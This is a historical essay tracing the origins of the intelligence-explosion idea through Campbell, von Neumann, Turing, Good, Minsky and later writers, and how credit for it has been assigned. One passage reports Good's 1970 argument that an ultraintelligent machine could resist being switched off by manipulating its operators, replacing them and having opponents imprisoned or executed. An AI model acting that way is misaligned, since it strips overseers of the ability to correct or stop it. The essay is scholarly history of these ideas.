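The machines also build weapons, including a fleet of nearly ten thousand small fighting ships, and screens to protect the last two humans. But in the main line of development, the science machines design F-1, F-1 designs F-2, and F-2 designs the sphere, each better than the machine that designed it. F-1 wrecks its own generators while building F-2, and F-2 says that F-1 isn't worth repairing because "my type is better". Machines in the story can also redesign themselves. One works out the invaders' defensive screen and builds it from its own parts before the human scientists have finished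 discussing the problem.

Campbell therefore had the second and third elements in print eighteen years before Turing's article in *Mind*. He also had the first, with one qualification. The human scientist Roal tells the machines that they are already far more intelligent than people, yet they depend on him for the leaps of imagination that their logic can't make. F-1 builds F-2 after following Roal's thoughts about why the electron and proton in a hydrogen atom never collide. Before F-2 builds the sphere, it tells the two men that it is going "to fashion that which you hinted". For most of the story, then, the machines are better than people at nearly everything except having the idea for the next machine, which is the ability that an intelligence explosion requires. The sphere may not need such help, but Campbell doesn't show it designing anything.

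The story only hints at the fourth element. Roal says that the machines' evolution "overnight leaps ahead to new heights", while human evolution takes thousands of years. But he attributes this to how easily machines can change, and the steps don't get any quicker. Building F-1 takes a day. F-1 seems to build F-2 in minutes, but F-2 then needs many hours for the power plant and the sphere. The series stops there, after too few steps to be a runaway process. F-2 narrates the story 125,000 years later, when there are millions of beings of pure force, and it regards them as the final stage.

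Muehlhauser mentions the story only as a cross-reference to Butler, under the heading of machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. But in the story invaders kill the human race and the machines try to save it, so it would fit much better beside Good.

### Good's remark about science fiction

Good knew that the idea had already appeared in science fiction. In 1965, just after his line about the last invention, he remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point "outside of science fiction". The point was presumably that line together with the reasoning that led up to it. So Good claimed only to be one of the few people making it seriously.

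He gave neither a title nor an author for the story about the machine that feared for its job, and the plot alone is not enough to identify it. It can hardly be Campbell's story, in which F-1 ruins itself to build its replacement and F-2 cheerfully accepts that its own kind is obsolete. Whoever wrote it had already thought of asking a machine to design its own successor.

Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) doesn't fit either, because its computers don't refuse, but it states the third element better than Campbell did. In the distant future, each great computer designs and builds a more capable successor, and people no longer take part. Each computer spends a million years or more gathering the data it needs, so although the machines exceed humans and repeatedly design better designers, there is no explosion.

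### Near contemporaries

Several scientists published related ideas between Turing's death and the year after Good's paper. In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They listed self-improvement among the topics for study. They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably do things best described as self-improvement, and that some schemes for this deserved further work. This is the second element and perhaps a hint of the third, but they did not discuss how far or how fast self-improvement might go.

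W. Ross Ashby, to whom Turing had written about the ACE, published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956. He treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possibilities. A person who can say what a good answer must do can leave the selecting to a machine, just as someone who can pull a lever can leave the lifting to a crane. Twenty yes-or-no choices, for example, give about a million possible answers, and the machine can find one that nobody would have found unaided. This was a serious argument that a machine could exceed its designer, but it concerns a single step of amplification. To turn it into Good's argument, one would have to give the machine the problem of designing a better amplifier, and then give that amplifier the same problem.

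The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, whose suggestion led von Neumann to study automata on a grid of cells, recalled in a 1958 tribute to him a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers adopted the word "singularity" for the consequences of an intelligence explosion, but Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in his account of the conversation. He also did not connect the acceleration with what von Neumann had said in 1949 about automata that build better automata.

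Minsky came closest to Good's idea in "Artificial Intelligence", an article in *Scientific American* in September 1966. He wrote that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, a rapid evolutionary process would begin, and the world would not be the same afterwards. He expected a machine to improve both itself and its model of itself. That is a good reason to expect repeated improvement, since a machine that understands itself better can make better changes. Minsky may have arrived at this independently, which would support Muehlhauser's view that such ideas have more than one source. But his article appeared after Good's paper and seven years after the IBM report, so Minsky doesn't have priority over Good.

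The table applies the four elements to these authors as strictly as the earlier tables did to Turing and Good.

| Author and date | Machines exceed humans | A machine works on machine design or its own program | The result is better at that work, so the step repeats | The repetition makes progress explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | Stated | Hinted: machines make machines, with human help | Absent | Absent |
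| Campbell, 1932 | Stated, but people supply key ideas | Stated | Stated | Hinted: machines evolve overnight |
| Von Neumann, 1949 | Absent | Hinted: automata build from descriptions | Hinted: each makes a more capable one | Stated, but of complexity |
| McCulloch, 1952 | Absent | Stated | Hinted: the new machine also learns and builds | Absent |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Absent | Stated | Hinted | Absent |
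| Ashby, 1956 | Stated as a possibility | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Asimov, 1956 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Ulam, 1958 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Hinted: technology accelerates |
| Minsky, 1966 | Hinted | Stated | Hinted: the machine improves its model of itself | Stated |

### The reply for Good

A defender of Good can reply that none of these writers joined all four elements in one argument before he did. Butler described the takeover, Ashby the machine that surpasses its designer, and Ulam the acceleration, but an intelligence explosion requires all three to follow from machines designing better machines.

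Von Neumann does not defeat this reply. He gave an argument, and he may have used the word "explosive", but his automata build from descriptions they did not write, and he did not say they would surpass people. The 1952 manuscript could have supplied the missing designer if he had continued it. He did, however, describe machines whose products keep improving before Good did, and he had already said that this could happen only above a critical size.

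Campbell is harder to answer. In his story, machines more intelligent than people design a succession of better machines, so anyone who credits the first person to publish that idea should choose him over both Turing and Good. The reply still holds because its standard is an argument that ends in an explosion. Campbell's series ends after a few steps, with a good deal of help from Roal, and Campbell gives no general reason why a better machine should be able to design a still better one.

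## Whether the idea passed from Turing to Good

Good had many opportunities to learn of the idea from Turing, but the evidence that he did is indirect. They discussed chess-playing machines during the war, wrote to each other about the brain in 1948, and later belonged to the same dining club. Good also knew Turing's 1950 paper and opened his 1962 essay with it. But none of Turing's known texts contains the whole idea, so Good could have got only parts of it from them. He could have worked out the rest himself or heard it in conversation.

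### Conversations at Bletchley Park

*A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) describes Good as the main statistician in teams under Turing and later under C. H. O'D. Alexander and Newman. The *Supplementary catalogue of papers and correspondence of Alan Mathison Turing FRS* (Alton and Harper, 1985) lists a page of proofs that Good labelled as a note Turing wrote for him in about 1943.

Andrew Hodges, in his biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983), dates Turing's discussions with Good about chess-playing machines to 1941. He says Turing developed these ideas in later meetings that also included Donald Michie, a young codebreaker who became a leading researcher in artificial intelligence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Donald Michie Home Page*, Michie's interest in programming human intelligence into machines began at Bletchley Park.

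These accounts are good evidence that the three men talked about machine intelligence, but they were written decades later. Hodges's book came out in 1983, 42 years after the conversations of 1941, and Michie's page mentions an award from 2001, so it was written no earlier than that. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine was already 18 years old in 1983, so anyone looking back might have confused what Turing said during the war with what Good wrote later. The conversations could easily have moved from a machine that learns chess to a machine that designs better machines, but neither account includes that step.

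### Letters and dinners

Good and Turing hardly overlapped at Manchester after the war, although biographical sketches sometimes describe them as working together there. Good was leaving Manchester as Turing was arriving, and on 25 July 1948 he wrote to Turing that they would have swapped towns by October (Turing Digital Archive, *AMT/K/1/76a*).

The Turing Digital Archive's catalogue entry for the correspondence between Turing and Good, *AMT/D/6-10*, shows that in October 1946 Turing commented on the manuscript of Good's book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, published in 1950. Between July and September 1948 they exchanged six letters about the number of neurons in the brain, and in the September letters they also discussed chess machines.

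The Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/K/1/77* summarises a letter of 18 September in which Turing took up the question of neurons, which Good had raised, and was glad that his own estimate had not been too far wrong. The letter also covers a chess machine that Turing had designed with the economist David Champernowne. He was about to write down its rules so that it could play a rival machine that Michie had helped to design. He also thought that the brain's limitations forced it into "thinking in analogies".

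The letters therefore show the two men discussing material that Good later used in his argument. In 1962 and 1965, Good used the number of neurons to estimate what an artificial brain would cost. That number helps to estimate the cost of the first ultraintelligent machine, but not to predict what the machine would do next. The archive's summaries mention neurons, chess and analogies, but not machines that design machines.

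Good wrote again on 3 October 1948, and later noted on the letter that Turing had not answered it. The catalogue lists no more letters between them until February 1953. They could also have met at the Ratio Club, which the neurologist John Bates founded in August 1949 and where young physiologists, mathematicians and engineers discussed cybernetics over dinner. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives, Turing joined after the first meeting, Good was also a member, and the club lasted until 1958. It was active when Turing published his paper in *Mind* and gave his radio talks, and when Good wrote his review of Hartree. If they ever discussed machines that improve machines, they are as likely to have done so at a club dinner as at Bletchley Park.

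Good could also have influenced Turing. He was Turing's colleague, asked him questions and sent him his drafts. They had been talking about machines for nine years when Turing wrote in 1950 that machines would soon help to write their own programs, and Turing might have got that idea partly from Good. After years of conversation, neither man would necessarily have known which of them had first suggested a particular idea.

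### When Turing's texts became readable

Most of Turing's writing on intelligent machines was not in print when Good was developing his argument. The dates of first printing below come mainly from *A full listing of Turing's papers*. The last three columns show whether Good could have read each text in print before he wrote his 1951 review, his June 1959 report and his 1965 paper.

| Text | First audience | First printing | By the 1951 review | By June 1959 | By 1965 |
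|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design for the ACE, 1945 | National Physical Laboratory | 1972 | No | No | No |
| Lecture on the ACE, 1947 | London Mathematical Society | 1986 | No | No | No |
| *Intelligent Machinery*, 1948 | National Physical Laboratory | 1968 | No | No | No |
| *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* | Readers of *Mind* | 1950 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, about 1951 | Radio listeners | 1959 | No | Probably not | Yes |
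| *Can Digital Computers Think?*, 1951 | Radio listeners | 1999 | No | No | No |
| Discussion with Newman and others, 1952 | Radio listeners | 1999 | No | No | No |
| Article on chess | Readers of *Faster than Thought* | 1953 | No | Yes | Yes |

The 1950 paper was easy to find. The anthology *The World of Mathematics* reprinted it in 1956 as "Can a Machine Think", and Good cited both printings in 1962. The article on chess appeared in a book edited by B. V. Bowden, the physicist whose objection Good answered in 1965.

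Turing's talk about machines taking control first appeared in print in his mother Sara Turing's biography of him, *Alan M. Turing* (1959), 37 years before *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996. The talk is probably in the chapter "Computing Machinery", because the chapter on his broadcasts is only two pages long. Good could have read it while he was writing his 1962 essay and 1965 paper.

Good had probably already written about an explosion when the biography came out. His IBM report is dated 2 June 1959, and the reviews of the biography in the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/A/32* begin on 28 November. But he might have seen the talk in typescript. In 1956 Mrs Turing asked him for his memories of her son, and between November 1957 and May 1958 they exchanged eight more letters and cards, mainly about the writing and publication of her book. He gave his IBM lecture in December 1958,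 seven months after the last of these. The archive also holds her copies of three private letters between Turing and Good from 1948, which Good also kept, so she could have shown him other papers in return.

The timing suggests that Good may have got the idea from Turing's talk, but the talk does not mention a machine that designs another, so Good could not have taken the most important part of the argument from it.

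Good could also have heard the talk on the radio, and he might have seen the unpublished typescripts. The 1948 report is the most plausible source, because Turing wrote it in the year they were corresponding about neurons. But few people seem to have known the report well. It described networks of neuron-like parts that training could organise, yet the other British pioneers of such networks, including Ashby and Uttley of the Ratio Club, did not mention Turing's version in their 1950s publications. Michie helped make the report better known when he and Meltzer placed it at the front of their conference proceedings, *Machine Intelligence Volume 5* (Meltzer and Michie, 1969).

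Good's 1951 sentence about a machine that does its own programming is too early to owe much to the radio talks. His review appeared under *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* in the first part of the journal's 1951 volume, so he had probably finished it before the broadcast of 15 May. If he took that idea from Turing, he got it from either the *Mind* paper of October 1950 or a conversation.

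### A possible trace of the atomic pile

The best textual evidence that something passed from Turing to Good is the phrase "the critical size". Turing applied it to the atomic pile in his 1950 paper, and Good applied it to mechanical brains in 1959.

Good knew that paper, so he may well have had Turing's pile in mind. But the phrase was in common use by 1959, more than a decade after the first atomic bombs, and it appears in von Neumann's 1949 Illinois lectures. Good also had his own interest in the mathematics of chain reactions. In 1963 he published a paper on cascade theory, the study of processes in which each event can set off several more.

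Good could at most have taken from Turing's comparison the image of a threshold beyond which growth sustains itself, because the comparison does not include brains that design better brains.

### Whom Good credited

Good credited others generously and often named Turing. In the 1951 review he mentioned Turing twice in two pages. He called a way of drawing computer circuits the "McCulloch-Pitts-von Neumann-Turing notation", and wrote that the problem of programming a machine to think for itself had received attention "from Turing and others".

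In the review, Good credited Turing and others only with attention to the question of a suitable program. His sentence about the threshold between an inferior and a superior machine comes three sentences later, where he names no one. A defender of Turing can argue that the earlier credit covers the whole passage, since in between Good says that the machine would need a source of random numbers, which Turing also favoured. But when Good returned to the threshold in 1962 and 1965, he cited the review as his own.

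Good's 1962 essay opens with Turing's 1950 paper, which Good thought had disposed of many philosophical objections and probably encouraged people to write learning programs. He did not name Turing in the passage on explosive development, though elsewhere in the notes he credited other people for much smaller points. He named a Polish author who had suggested that a machine that poses problems might be more economical than one that solves them, and he thanked R. A. Fairthorne for warning him privately that experiments on small artificial networks could mislead.

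Good's 1965 paper follows the same pattern. Good recalled that Newman had told him privately in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". He finished his first draft in 1963, so he had remembered the remark and its author for 17 years. He credited another researcher with an estimate given orally at a conference, and traced the idea that mental processes form a hierarchy back to the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall in the early nineteenth century. For the intelligence explosion, he cited three of his own works and mentioned science fiction.

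The reference list of that paper contains works by five founding members of the Ratio Club (Ashby, MacKay, Sholl, Uttley and Walter) but none by Turing. His absence is less significant than it looks, because Good listed only works that he mentioned in the text, and most of the paper is about how networks of neurons might store memories and meanings, a subject those five men had studied. For artificial intelligence in general, he referred readers to a bibliography by Minsky.

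Good was even more careful about Turing's ideas in statistics. One of them is now called the Good–Turing method, and it estimates how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them belong to species that turn up only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly

50/1,000 = 5%.

The method also corrects the counts for species already seen. If *n*₁ species turn up once and *n*₂ turn up twice, it changes the count for each species seen once from 1 to 2*n*₂/*n*₁. With 50 species caught once and 20 caught twice, the corrected count is 0.8, and the reduction leaves some probability for species not yet caught. Good published the method in 1953, in a paper on the population frequencies of species. He wrote to Turing that February about publishing it, and the catalogue records that their correspondence dealt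 with Turing's permission.

The other idea was a way to weigh evidence. One divides the probability of a clue under one hypothesis by its probability under another. The result, now called a Bayes factor, shows how strongly the clue supports the first hypothesis over the second, and one multiplies the odds by it. For example, if a clue is four times as likely when a guess is right as when it is wrong, odds of 1 to 10 become 4 to 10. In 1958, the year of the IBM lecture, Good credited this method to both Turing and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who had developed it independently. After the secrecy about Bletchley Park eased, Good (1979), in *Studies in the history of probability and statistics*, devoted an article to Turing's wartime statistics.

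### What Good's silence shows

Good does not mention Turing in his passages on the intelligence explosion. Given his habits, he would probably have credited Turing if he had known that he owed him the idea, as he did for the statistical methods. His 1965 remark that people seldom made the point "outside of science fiction" also suggests that he did not knowingly take it from Turing. If Turing had made the point to him, Good would have had an obvious exception to mention, though "seldom" leaves room for exceptions.

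One can apply Turing's own method of weighing evidence here. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three explanations start out equally likely: Good had the idea himself, he knowingly took it from Turing, or he absorbed it in conversation and forgot where it came from. Suppose also that he would have left Turing out in only three cases out of ten if he knew of the debt, but always under the other two explanations. The probabilities, given his silence, are then:

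| Explanation | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good had the idea himself | 33% | 100% | 43% |
| He knowingly took it from Turing | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| He absorbed it and forgot the source | 33% | 100% | 43% |

Good did not credit Turing with the idea in 1962 or 1965. This is strong evidence that he did not borrow it deliberately, but it does not help decide whether he thought of it himself or had forgotten a conversation with Turing. The two omissions should also count more or less as one piece of evidence, because once Good had decided that the idea was his, he would naturally go on citing himself.

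The figure of three in ten could be too low if wartime secrecy kept Good quiet. People who had worked at Bletchley Park were supposed to say they had worked for the Foreign Office, and Mrs Turing's biography has a chapter called "War Work in the Foreign Office". Good could not have written in 1959 that Turing had told him something in the hut where they broke naval ciphers. If secrecy would have kept him quiet nine times out of ten, the probability of a deliberate borrowing falls only from 33% to 31%.

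But secrecy is a weak explanation. Good credited Turing with two statistical ideas from their codebreaking work while that work was still secret, because he could do so without revealing that the ideas came from codebreaking. A conversation about future machines would have been even easier to acknowledge, since he needed only to write "private communication", as he did for Newman.

Forgetting is more plausible. Good admitted in a note to the 1962 essay that he had overlooked an article by the philosopher Michael Scriven when he wrote about whether a robot could feel pain. He could therefore miss a predecessor, but he corrected this omission when he noticed it. Good remembered Newman's remark about rough paper for 17 years, so he would probably have remembered Turing telling him outright that machines would design ever better machines. He might have forgotten the idea if it had developed over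 several evenings, with Michie and others joining in, and no single remark had contained it.

### Documents that could settle the question

Good's letters to Mrs Turing from November and December 1956 are the most promising source. She had asked for his recollections of her son for a biography, and the catalogue mentions stories about the silver that Turing buried. Good wrote the letters two years before his IBM lecture, when he had not yet published anything about an explosion that could influence his memory. It would be close to proof if he told her that Turing had expected machines to design better machines, but his silence would mean less, since she might not have asked about such things.

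The correspondence of 1957 and 1958 could show whether she sent Good the radio talk. Good's unanswered letter to Turing of 3 October 1948 also matters, because it directly followed the exchange about neurons and chess machines. If Good proposed in that letter that a machine might design its successor, it would be written evidence that the idea was his more than ten years before the IBM report, and that he told Turing about it.

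Virginia Tech holds Good's papers, including a group called "Early Notes on Electronic Computers" that contains a note of 4 May 1947 on "The Baby Machine". Notes like these might show how he arrived at the sentence in the 1951 review, and drafts of the IBM lecture could show how he arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion.

The Wellcome Collection's *Dining Club* lists notices of Ratio Club meetings for the years after 1948. These could at least show what the members planned to discuss. IBTimes UK's *Alan Turing's lost letters and AI research papers found* reports that the University of Manchester found 148 of Turing's documents in a cabinet, including a handwritten draft about a 1951 radio programme on artificial intelligence. A letter from Good in that file, or a passage about machines designing machines that Turing cut from the draft, would be new evidence. The *Papers of Max Newman*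 include letters by Good and Michie, filed alongside correspondence with the computer historian Brian Randell about Colossus. Good and Michie's letters were written long after the war, so even a clear statement that Turing had the idea first would need support from an older source.

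## How credit has been assigned

Most later writers credit Good, and nearly all of them cite the same paragraph of his 1965 paper, in which he defined the ultraintelligent machine and predicted an intelligence explosion. Some say he originated the idea, while others say only that he set out the argument or gave its best-known statement. Fewer writers cite Turing, and some of those who do credit him with more than he said.

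### How one paragraph became the standard quotation

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, helped make Good's paragraph famous. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that creating greater-than-human intelligence would set off a runaway, which he called "the Singularity". He presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and the *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter. Vinge noted that von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the conversation Ulam remembered, but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technological progress. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway".

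Vinge quoted Good's definition, his argument and his line about the last invention, including the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. After an ellipsis, he added a sentence from the paper's conclusions that forecasts such a machine within the twentieth century. The ellipsis removes Good's remark that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, which was the only acknowledgment of predecessors in Good's paragraph. Without it, Good looks like the sole source of the idea.

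Chalmers (2010) and Yudkowsky (2013) both end Good's sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make", omitting his condition that the machine be docile. Yudkowsky cites Chalmers and may have followed him, or they may have made the same cut independently. Nick Bostrom restored the condition in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes whether AI could speed up its own development, gives the shortest version of Good's argument. It quotes only his claims that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It omits his definition of such a machine and his premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity, which turns his argument into a bare assertion.

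Good's earlier texts were harder to find and to quote. His 1951 sentence about self-programming is in a book review and doesn't mention an explosion. The 1959 passage is at the end of an IBM report on perceptrons, and the 1962 essay describes an explosion of science rather than intelligence. The 1965 paragraph makes sense by itself and contains the definition, the argument and the name. Searching for the origin of the phrase "intelligence explosion" also leads to 1965, because it doesn't appear in the three earlier texts.

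Muehlhauser restored the 1959 report to the history of the idea in 2012. In November 2013 he added the 1951 sentence in a comment on his timeline, saying that it "hints toward" an intelligence explosion. These additions had little effect on how others cited Good. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published while Muehlhauser ran it, still begins with the 1965 paragraph.

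Good has lost some credit because his other texts have been neglected. Vinge complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", meaning those of the runaway. The complaint is fair to the paragraph but not to Good, who in 1959 had mentioned the possible extermination of the human race. He went much further in a 1970 paper, from which Muehlhauser quotes. Good argued that people could not rely on switching off an ultraintelligent machine, because it could influence who controlled the switch. It might recommend older operators who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good published this 23 years before Vinge's essay, but the paper was briefly famous for the details it gave away about his secret wartime work with Turing.

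### Whom later writers name

By 2026 the idea had become a practical question, as AI companies were using their systems to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help. They write that "This is called recursive self-improvement", but don't attribute the term. They mention neither Good nor Turing, though they credit Thomas Edison with the saying that genius is mostly perspiration and use Amdahl's law, a computing principle named after Gene Amdahl.

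Three months later Clark co-wrote an academic paper on the same subject. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and cites both Good and Turing in its first sentence. Clark's two publications suggest that whether an author names a founder depends partly on the kind of publication. The academic paper has 92 references, while the company essay has eight footnotes and no bibliography.

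Other papers divide the credit. Cunningham and colleagues say that the term "recursive self-improvement" "plausibly originated with" Yudkowsky, who was extending Good's argument. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) dates the hypothesis of runaway growth to Good and credits Yudkowsky with making the idea of recursive self-improvement more precise by limiting it to improvements in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), a newsletter article, says only that Good "most famously articulated" the idea, which leaves open whether anyone had it before him.

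In a 2015 paper on self-improving software, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy starts with Turing's child machine and presents Good, Minsky and von Neumann as having taken up Turing's approach. Wikipedia's article on the singularity instead attributes the intelligence explosion model to Good, and its article on existential risk from AI says that he "originated" the concept.

| Work | Person credited | Text and date cited | Claim |
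|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Good; von Neumann for the word "singularity" | Good, 1965; Ulam's tribute, 1958 | Good "captured the essence of the runaway" |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Good | 1965 | Good "set out" the basic argument |
| Muehlhauser, 2012 | Good; von Neumann; Turing for takeover | Good, 1959; von Neumann, 1948–49; Turing, 1951 | Von Neumann had a "precursor idea" |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Good | 1965 | It is "I. J. Good's thesis" |
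| Bostrom, 2014 | Good | 1965 | Good "might have been the first" |
| Yampolskiy, 2015 | Turing, followed by Good, Minsky and von Neumann | Turing, 1950; the others, 1966 | The others took up Turing's approach |
| Online encyclopedia, article on the singularity | Good | 1965 | It is Good's "model" |
| Online encyclopedia, article on existential risk | Good; Turing for takeover | Good, 1965; Turing, 1951 | Good "originated the concept" |
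| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nobody | None | None |
| *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, July 2026 | Good; Yudkowsky for a more precise version | Good, 1965; Yudkowsky, 2001 and 2007 | The hypothesis "dates back to" Good |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Good, Turing and three authors of a 2026 article | Good, dated 1966; Turing, 1951 | Computer scientists "have long theorized" it |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Good for the argument; Yudkowsky for the term | Good, 1965; Yudkowsky, 2001 and 2008 | The term "plausibly originated with" Yudkowsky |
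| *RSI Is the New AGI*, 2026 | Good | 1965 | Good "most famously articulated" it |

Twelve of the thirteen works name Good, and eleven of those rely on his 1965 paper. Four cite Turing. Muehlhauser and the encyclopedia cite him for the prediction that machines would take control, which he did make. The other two, by Yampolskiy and by Chan and colleagues, place him in the history of machines that improve machines.

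### Where the attributions go wrong

The clearest case of Turing receiving credit for Good's argument is the opening sentence of Chan and colleagues' paper. They write that computer scientists have long expected AI systems to "design ever-better successors" and so to produce systems that rapidly outperform humans. They cite Good's paper, Turing's 1951 radio talk and a 2026 article by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas for the whole sentence. Turing's talk supports only part of it. He said that machines would outstrip people, but he described a schoolmaster teaching a machine, not machines designing their successors.

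Yampolskiy makes a subtler mistake about Turing's child machine. It belongs in a history of machines that learn, but a human experimenter designs each new version. Yampolskiy also dates the statements by Good, Minsky and von Neumann to 1966 and remarks on the coincidence, but only their publication dates coincide. Von Neumann gave his lectures in 1949 and Good wrote his IBM report in 1959, so the earliest statement came 17 years before Minsky's.

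An ellipsis in Muehlhauser's timeline makes Turing's talk look more like a forecast of an explosion. Muehlhauser quotes Turing's remark that machines would soon outstrip people, then skips to the sentence beginning "At some stage therefore", in which the machines take control. In the omitted sentence, Turing says that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversation. Without these reasons, the "therefore" seems to refer only to the speed at which machines overtake people. Muehlhauser then describes Good's explosion as a particular mechanism for a rapid transition to machine takeover, so his two entries read like a general prediction by Turing followed by Good's explanation of it.

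Muehlhauser also gave von Neumann more credit over time. The March 2012 timeline calls von Neumann's idea a precursor. In a comment that May, Muehlhauser suggested that von Neumann "may have been the first" to speak explicitly of machines creating machines more intelligent than themselves. The passage he quoted in support is about complication and does not mention intelligence.

Some accounts alter what Good said. An article in Scientific American presents his idea as a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself, with each version smarter and better able to improve, but in the 1965 paragraph one machine designs another. Good did discuss machines that improve themselves, but as an answer to the objection that a machine might refuse to build its replacement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more accurate on this point because it describes a feedback process in technological development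 that need not involve a program rewriting its own code. However, it says Good's machines "help design" their successors, whereas he expected them to do the designing.

The encyclopedia's article on existential risk correctly cites Turing as a source for the idea of machine takeover, but it describes him as predicting that "artificial general intelligences" would take control. That term came into use decades after his death, and using it makes his talk sound closer to the present debate than it was.

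Turing has also missed some credit. Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's multiplication factor *k* was 1.0006, enough to double its neutron level every two minutes. Yudkowsky asks whether self-improving machines could become "supercritical" in a similar way. Turing had applied the same comparison to minds and machines in 1950, but Yudkowsky does not mention this in the passage and may well have thought of the comparison independently. Yudkowsky's version is closer to Good's idea, because Yudkowsky uses *k* for the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence, whereas Turing's comparison was about ideas prompting other ideas.

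### Merton on discovery and fame

The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote the best-known theory of why scientists care about priority. In "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), he argued that science rewards originality mainly through recognition for being first, so scientists defend their priority even when they have no money at stake. Good's habit of citing his own earlier texts fits this theory, but he never quarrelled over priority with Turing, who died before Good published anything about an explosion. The rival claims come from later writers. They may have a motive of their own, since a founder as famous as Turing makes a speculative subject look respectable, but nothing in their texts shows that they acted on it.

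In 1961 Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. If he was right, it is unsurprising that Campbell, von Neumann, Good and Minsky all wrote about machines that produce better machines. Whether this counts as multiple discovery depends on how precisely the idea is defined. Before 1966, Campbell, von Neumann and Good had all had the broad idea that machines could build better machines. The narrower idea is that machines more intelligent than people would design ever better designers, and that this would cause an explosion. Good is the only person known to have had it before Minsky. It is also unclear how independent the four were, because Good had read science fiction containing the idea.

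Merton called an earlier statement an "adumbration" if it only dimly resembles a later idea and its author does not follow up the implications. Turing's atomic pile analogy and Good's 1951 sentence about a machine that does its own programming are both examples. Merton warned that scholars who look for such resemblances tend to find them, because they already know the later idea.

In 1968, Merton described the "Matthew effect", the tendency for the more famous of two scientists who do similar work to receive most of the credit. He named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. Most writers have not credited Turing with the intelligence explosion in this way, although he is much more famous than Good. They more often use his fame to introduce Good. Bostrom calls Good the chief statistician of Turing's codebreaking team, and Yudkowsky says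 in a footnote that Good worked with Turing on early computer designs.

Good has benefited from something like the Matthew effect. Writers who need a source for the intelligence explosion see that others cite his 1965 paper, so they cite it too. These citations make the paper better known, but they aren't new evidence that Good was first, because the writers may have copied the attribution without checking it.

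The essay by Favaro and Clark illustrates another of Merton's ideas, "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source. Few engineers, for example, cite Newton when they calculate a force. By 2026 recursive self-improvement was familiar enough for an AI company to define it in a sentence without mentioning anyone.

### Stigler's law and Skinner's warning

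In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this "Stigler's law of eponymy" and credited Merton with the idea, so that the law would apply to itself. One of his explanations was that names are chosen by working scientists, who usually have no special knowledge of history and honour the person they associate with the subject.

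The intelligence explosion isn't named after anyone, but phrases such as "Good's thesis" have nearly the same effect. Stigler's law is a reason to check such phrases, and checking turns up Campbell's story and von Neumann's lectures. The law gives no particular reason to favour Turing. If three out of four such attributions are wrong, and five other candidates, including Turing, are equally likely to have been first, then before looking at any texts one would give Good a 25% chance and Turing 15%.

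The last figure is the chance that Turing had the idea first and passed it to Good, assuming such a transfer happens in one case in four.

The historian Quentin Skinner gave the strongest reasons for reading Turing cautiously. In "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969), he criticised historians who treat a later doctrine as something that earlier authors were trying to express. Such historians turn scattered remarks into a theory, then praise an author for anticipating it or blame him for not completing it. For example, historians had credited the fourteenth-century writer Marsilius of Padua with the separation of powers because of a few remarks about a ruler's executive role.

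The case for Turing is open to the same criticism, because it treats the self-altering tables from 1947, the search for programs from 1948 and the atomic pile from 1950 as parts of one doctrine. Skinner used the term "mythology of coherence" for the assumption that an author's statements must form a system. Turing wrote these passages for different purposes, so a historian who follows Skinner would interpret each one separately.

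Skinner also proposed a test. One cannot say that an author meant something if he could never have accepted it as a correct description of what he meant. Turing could have accepted that his 1951 talk predicted machines taking control. He might have agreed that machines would one day design better machines, but he could hardly have accepted that the talk predicted this, since it does not mention the idea.

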